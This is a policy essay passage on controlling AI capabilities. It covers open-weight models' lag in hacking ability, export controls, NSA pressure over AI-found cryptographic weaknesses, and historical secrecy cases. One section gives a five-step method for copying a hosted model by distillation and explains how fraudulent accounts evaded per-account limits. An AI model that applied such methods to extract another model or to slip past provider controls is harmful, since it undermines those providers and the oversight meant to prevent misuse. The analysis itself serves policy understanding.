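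A lag measured in months can also hide the fact that a model lacks an ability altogether. Testers at NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 trials, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. In Moonshot's in-house test of the same kind of task, which gave K3 a hint and the source code, the model succeeded a third of the time. By November, Moonshot had published a model that succeeded four times out of five on that test. Open models therefore went from weak to strong on one dangerous skill in a little over three months, while the average lag hardly changed.

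### What the lag is worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag preparation time, and its value depends on how quickly defenders fix things.

Anthropic gave its vetted partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out 30 weeks later. By late May, about seven weeks into that period, developers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. At that pace, they would have patched about 416, or roughly a quarter, by November. The pace may well have improved, since many of the disclosures were still recent in May and developers need time to work through a backlog. But on these figures, a lag of six or seven months seems too short for volunteers who maintain software, even if it is long enough for a company like Mozilla.

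Open-source developers often publish corrected code before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into exploits that needed only one click from the victim. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The lag between closed and open-weight models does not help defenders against this kind of attack, because the fix itself reveals the flaw. They have to deliver updates faster.

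In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious disclosures in October that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. If that is right, the lag will help most where a few companies can push fixes to nearly everyone, as with phones and browsers, and least in places such as hospitals and small utilities that run old equipment and rarely update it.

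None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A few months' delay would help less against a pathogen than against hacking, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than most software patches.

### What open weights make possible

The properties that make a published model hard to control also make it useful. People who download it can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of AISI's work on how models behave internally.

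In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on a law-and-economics blog, Stout (2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but that open models running locally could check them for phishing and suspicious activity. AISI's figures support the point about price, though attackers can use the cheaper models too. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

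Cheap alternatives also limit what the leading companies can charge and let customers switch. The June order gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that no other government could switch off. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model together with its data and code.

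Few of these uses need a model that can break into the Linux kernel. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would not affect the Māori broadcaster. The programmer and the security team are harder cases because they want the skills that make a model good at hacking. Moonshot's experience suggests that those skills come with general programming ability, so a developer cannot easily publish a model that has one without the other.

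American limits could also change who supplies open models without reducing the supply. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. People have built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If American companies stopped publishing, most of their users would probably move to Chinese models, which are already free.

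### Rules that left open models out

The US government considered restricting open weights before the Chinese models caught up, but decided against it. In July 2024, after seeking public comments, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

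The United States introduced its first export control written specifically for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, even to a data centre it used itself. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann points out that the authorities can usually prove such a transfer only through specialised audits and digital forensics.

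The rule did not cover models with public weights. The Department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and that open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since requiring licences for them would have protected nothing. The exclusion for published material would have kept open weights outside the rules anyway, unless the Department had written an exception to it, as it did for encryption and gun files.

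A rule based on training operations might also have missed its targets. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the open model it released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, also below the threshold.

The control on model weights never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. It said the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with countries that faced tighter limits on chips. These complaints were mostly about chips rather than weights.

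### The dispute over Kimi K3

The subject came up again in July 2026, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3, announced six days earlier, by copying the abilities of Anthropic's Fable through mass questioning. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. According to MacCarthy, officials also suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models, and Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies campaigned against these proposals. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

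A ban would have been hard to write. Stout, who opposes a ban, points out that putting Moonshot on the Entity List would stop Americans from selling to the company but not from downloading its model. The Commerce Department's exclusion for published material would generally protect the weights, and the exemption for informational materials in emergency sanctions law would probably protect them too. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The Commerce Department could change its exclusion, but only Congress could remove the exemption. Either change would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

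The government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy wants the review to cover them and the government to ban any model that fails. Hugging Face would have to remove a banned model, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to refuse to run it. The journalist Tony Peng objects that people share weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that gun bans have improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

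Model weights are more like gun files than guns, and bans on gun files did little against anyone who already had a copy. MacCarthy's argument about cloud companies is stronger, because most people can't use a model the size of K3 without renting chips. A ban applied to cloud companies would mainly affect ordinary businesses and criminals with little money. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service or anyone using a cloud company beyond the US government's reach.

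According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, and by 4 December Congress had passed none of the three. Requiring approval makes more sense for open weights than for hosted models, since officials can still have a hosted model switched off if they change their minds.

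But such a licence would bind American developers most firmly, and they do not make the strongest open models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Congress had already stopped every American company from publishing weights, K3.1 Pro would still be the best model available to download. Licensing would matter more if an American company planned to publish a model better than any existing open one, or if licensing were combined with an agreement with China, as MacCarthy proposes.

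Until then, a few Chinese companies will make the most important decisions about releasing weights. Moonshot has said that it does not want its open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable at exploiting flaws that in August 2026 it held back the weights, planning to wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

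## Controlling know-how: findings, staff and copied capability

A company can secure its model's weights and still lose control of what it learned in building the model. Researchers publish findings, employees change jobs, and a rival can train its own model on the answers a hosted model gives to paying customers. Governments have tried for decades to restrict this kind of knowledge, as American officials did with university cryptographers in the late 1970s.

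### Review before publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning an October symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that presenting papers on cryptography to an audience that included foreigners could break the arms export rules. The agency later said that it had not asked Meyer to write.

The letter frightened people for a few months. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, but could not promise graduate students the same protection, so Hellman presented the students' papers. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped mailing their paper to the thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for it, and resumed in December. The magazine had already described the method in August, so the delay withheld little information.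 In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms rules to license private scientists' ideas about cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The government had more legal power over inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep a patent application secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. In spring 1978 the office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. In 1987 the office imposed an order on three Israeli researchers, including RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir, but withdrew it within days.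 The researchers had already presented the work at conferences.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise. A panel of academics convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida sat on the panel and dissented.

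The scheme had little effect. Some researchers submitted papers, the agency objected to few of them, and the practice faded. Its best-known objection came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. An outside reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on Usenet. Voluntary review could not restrain everyone who had read a draft, even when it restrained an author with government contracts to lose.

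### Six months for the hydrogen bomb

The government had a much stronger case with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as *restricted data* from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop someone from disclosing it.

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, used unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants to write an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's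 freedom for a while, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, a researcher found highly sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote a letter to a senator that contained much of the same information as the article and sent copies to newspapers. A Wisconsin paper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

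Nobody has publicly traced a weapons programme to the article. That is not very surprising, since a country that wants a hydrogen bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are far harder to get than the article. The order's failure therefore did little harm. If information had been the main obstacle, a six-month delay would have been a small benefit from the most severe restraint American law allows.

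### From HAWK to an unpublished weakness

In July 2026 the question of who should be the first to see a finding came up again, this time over findings produced by an AI model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview found at a cost of about $100,000 each.

One attack weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check whether a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break RSA. It had survived two years of expert review at NIST. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor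 of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers intended.

The other attack concerns AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack applies to a version with only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

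Anthropic handled these findings roughly as the 1981 panel might have wanted. It gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, told HAWK's designers in June, and published the full papers in July. Publication endangered no one because HAWK was not yet in use, and NIST learned of the flaw before it could adopt the scheme.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

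The government had announced the discoveries three days earlier without saying which encryption was flawed. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet, leaving everyone else to guess. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

### Who paused, and who says so

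Published accounts differ on what the government asked for and which companies complied. At the end of November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. A Reuters story of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), published by Axios the same day, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

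Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A lab that blocks its own staff's models from this work has stopped much of the research, so the statement and the Reuters story differ less than they appear to. The companies also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that they were not entirely happy.

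On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and described its role as protecting AI companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This general denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause on one subject.

Reuters also reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. They would go well beyond the scheme of 1981:

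| | Review scheme of 1981 | NSA proposals of 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Anyone writing a cryptography paper | AI companies, and possibly others |
| Who may do the work | Anyone | For sensitive work, people with a US security clearance |
| Sight of findings | Authors could send papers in before publishing | The NSA would get a first look at significant findings |
| Use of tools | No limits | Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI |
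| Legal force | Voluntary | Unclear |

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals were meant to be binding or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) also found the NSA's legal authority unclear, and reported that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. If the agency only makes requests, companies have no order to challenge in court. They also have reasons to agree, since the agency scrutinises their unreleased models.

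### Can anyone keep mathematics to themselves?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. On this view, officials are right to decide how companies do the work and who sees the results. The view has some merit, because a company that finds a way to read the world's messages has no obvious right to decide alone what happens next, and its security may not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the finding. VandeHei reports that some officials feared such a theft by China, and that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Like an atomic bomb, the attack requires something scarce besides knowledge, although rich governments have plenty of computing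 power.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans may not. The evidence mostly supports this. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that the discoveries did not depend on one team's rare insight. The model that attacked HAWK dates from April, and by December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched that model's successor in simulated cyberattacks. Kimi might do worse on ciphers, because breaking into networks and mathematics are different skills, but anyone with $100,000 worth of computing can now try.

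The government has also revealed to its rivals that there are weaknesses to find. According to the joint statement, these are in the mathematics and do not affect the new standards, which suggests that they affect the older public-key methods those standards replace, such as RSA. Officials could hardly avoid disclosing this, since they had to give people a reason to change their encryption, but it reduces how long secrecy can delay rivals.

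Keeping an attack secret gives banks, browser makers and governments time to replace the weak encryption, but it doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decrypt later. Stopping the search for new attacks leaves defenders unaware of other weaknesses. According to one of Reuters's sources, the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss because it leaves out the labs' unreleased models.

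Writing for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on such research could leave Americans more exposed to attack. For example, expert reviewers took two years to find a flaw in HAWK, a candidate for adoption by NIST. If outsiders cannot use strong models to test the next candidate, NIST may adopt it with an undetected flaw.

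NSA-approved researchers could do the testing, but cryptographers have reason to be wary because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator that the NSA had helped design, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the agency had built in a secret way to predict its output. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying favours secrecy, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. If the NSA saw findings first, it would know of weaknesses before its targets had repaired them. That might be useful for intelligence, but everyone else using the same encryption would bear the risk.

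### Rules about people

Know-how also travels with employees. The deemed export rule covers what they tell foreign colleagues, but in practice it affects chip designers more than people who train AI models, because most training methods are not on the control lists.

University work is mostly exempt. The Commerce rules leave out technology that arises from *fundamental research*, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A 1985 presidential directive set out the principle that the government should classify such research if it needs to control it. A professor can therefore discuss a new method with a Chinese doctoral student without a licence. An AI company that keeps the same method secret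 cannot rely on the exemption, and a researcher who agreed to let the NSA stop a paper probably could not either.

The proposed security clearances would be far stricter than the deemed export rule, which treats permanent residents like citizens, because a clearance normally requires citizenship. According to Geo News, one source said that some foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and lose the right to see it. Shamir and the other Israeli researchers faced nearly the same problem in 1987. Companies would have to seek exemptions or move foreign experts off the research, and some of those experts would presumably continue it abroad.

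Trade-secret law punishes theft after it has happened. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres into a personal account between May 2022 and spring 2023. Ding pasted the text into a notes program on a company laptop and saved it as PDFs, which hid the copying from Google's monitoring. Google discovered the theft only after learning that Ding had spoken at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

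The case may deter other engineers, but the material had been outside Google's control for over a year before the arrest. Trade-secret law also protects only what a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, or an engineer from using general skill in a new job. California, where the largest American AI labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any documents.

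China controls its own know-how more directly. In 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations, which TikTok depends on, to the list of exports needing a licence, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. Travel limits can stop researchers from emigrating or answering awkward questions abroad, but they also deprive them of conversations they would learn from. Chinese labs also reveal much of their know-how anyway by publishing their models and methods.

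### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation gets round controls on both weights and staff, because the person copying the model needs only its answers. Companies routinely use it on their own models, to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. A rival who wants to copy a hosted model would do roughly this:

1. Choose an ability, such as fixing faulty programs, and write a large number of questions that exercise it.
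2. Send the questions to the hosted model, the *teacher*, and save its answers, including any reasoning it shows.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the corrected programs to see whether they work.
4. Train another model, the *student*, to predict each answer word by word.
5. Test the student, find what it still does badly, and write more questions about that.

In step 4, training reduces a number called the loss. If the student gives probability *p* to the word that the teacher actually wrote next, then

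loss = −ln *p*

Suppose the student assigns a 20% probability to the next word in the teacher's output, which gives a loss of 1.61. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly, and if the probability rises to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. Over millions of words, the student learns to reason through problems the way the teacher does. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, so the student can learn by trial and error.

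In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable to build K3.

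Anthropic based its accusation on matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, and request details that it linked to particular laboratories' staff. Many accounts also made coordinated requests for the same narrow kinds of work. This is good evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

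The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copying helped. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would produce 33 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 450 times as many. Stolen answers on this scale cannot replace a model's basic training, though they could improve the later stage in which it learns to reason and use tools. Anyone using them still needs the engineers and chips to train a large model. The accusation about K3 raises a question of timing, since Fable had been on sale for only three days in June and part of July. This does not rule out copying, because 24,000 accounts asking 100 questions a day each would collect 16.5 million answers in a week.

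Simple limits fail because, by those figures, each fraudulent account sent fewer than 700 requests on average, which is not unusual for a programmer. Providers have therefore looked for patterns across accounts, checked identities more carefully and shared warning signs with one another. Some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is the most useful part to copy. This also hides the full reasoning from customers who want to see why a model gave an answer, and from outside safety researchers.

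The law gives the companies limited help. Their terms of service forbid using their models' answers to train a competing model, but suing a Chinese company for breach of contract is slow and uncertain. Copyright may not cover text that no human wrote. Trade-secret law generally permits people to learn from a product they have lawfully bought, though opening accounts under false names weakens that defence. Providers can make copying slower and more expensive, but they cannot stop it without refusing to sell their product.

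### Classifying AI research

Some people would go further and let the government classify AI research itself. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher take the Atomic Energy Act as their model. Designated agencies would decide which findings, including those made outside government, were too dangerous to publish. Anyone who published them would face the same penalties as for other classified information. The aim would be to keep methods for building dangerous AI from malicious actors.

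Mark and Scher point out that scientists, not generals, began nuclear secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany around 1940. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they relied on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding the graphite finding worked, and the case shows how much a single result can matter when a rival has made a mistake.

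The same history also shows the limits of secrecy. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to join Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret and published its results in 1939. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. If AI labs abruptly stopped publishing on cryptography, that could be just as informative. Mark and Scher concede that the basic science of the bomb was already public. Building one also required enormous plants, which governments could watch and refuse to supply. AI research needs large numbers of advanced chips, but testing a new idea takes far fewer.

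Existing law does not give the government this power. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act covers only people who apply for patents, and the export rules do not cover published work. None of these rules covers a private researcher who makes a dangerous discovery and wants to publish it, which may explain why the NSA asked the labs to stop instead of ordering them to.

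Mark and Scher think that Congress would have to pass a law, because courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great importance. The agency would also have to work quickly, since making a rule usually takes months or years, and by then a method may be out of date or widely known.

Congress could not remove the free-speech problem. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic research strongly and commercial research somewhat less, and a ban on publication would need the same proof of immediate, irreparable harm as in *The Progressive*'s case. A paper on training models more efficiently would almost certainly not meet that standard. A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use would come much closer, but officials and the two companies have already told the public that the weaknesses found in 2026 pose no immediate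 threat.
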